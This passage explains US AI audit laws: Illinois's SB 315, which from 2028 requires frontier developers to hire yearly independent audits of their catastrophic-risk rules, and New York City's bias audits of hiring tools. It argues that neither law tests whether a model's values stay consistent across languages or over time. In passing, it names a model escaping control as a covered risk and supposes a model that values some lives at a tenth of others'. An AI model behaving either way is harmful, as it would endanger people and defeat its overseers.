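Audit laws mostly concern risks other than shifting answers. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and their models exceed a certain amount of training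 computation.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on catastrophic risk. These rules cover incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or a model that escapes control. They would not cover a model that valued some people's lives at a tenth of others' unless it contributed to such an incident. Developers must list the languages each new model supports, and the auditor can check that the list exists. But the audit duty doesn't require anyone to test whether the model makes the same moral choices in those languages.

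New York City's law on hiring tools comes closer to a test of values. Since July 2023, it has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use for hiring, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. As Facchini points out, this assumes that the tool's behaviour won't change during that year, although the provider may replace the model behind it at any time.
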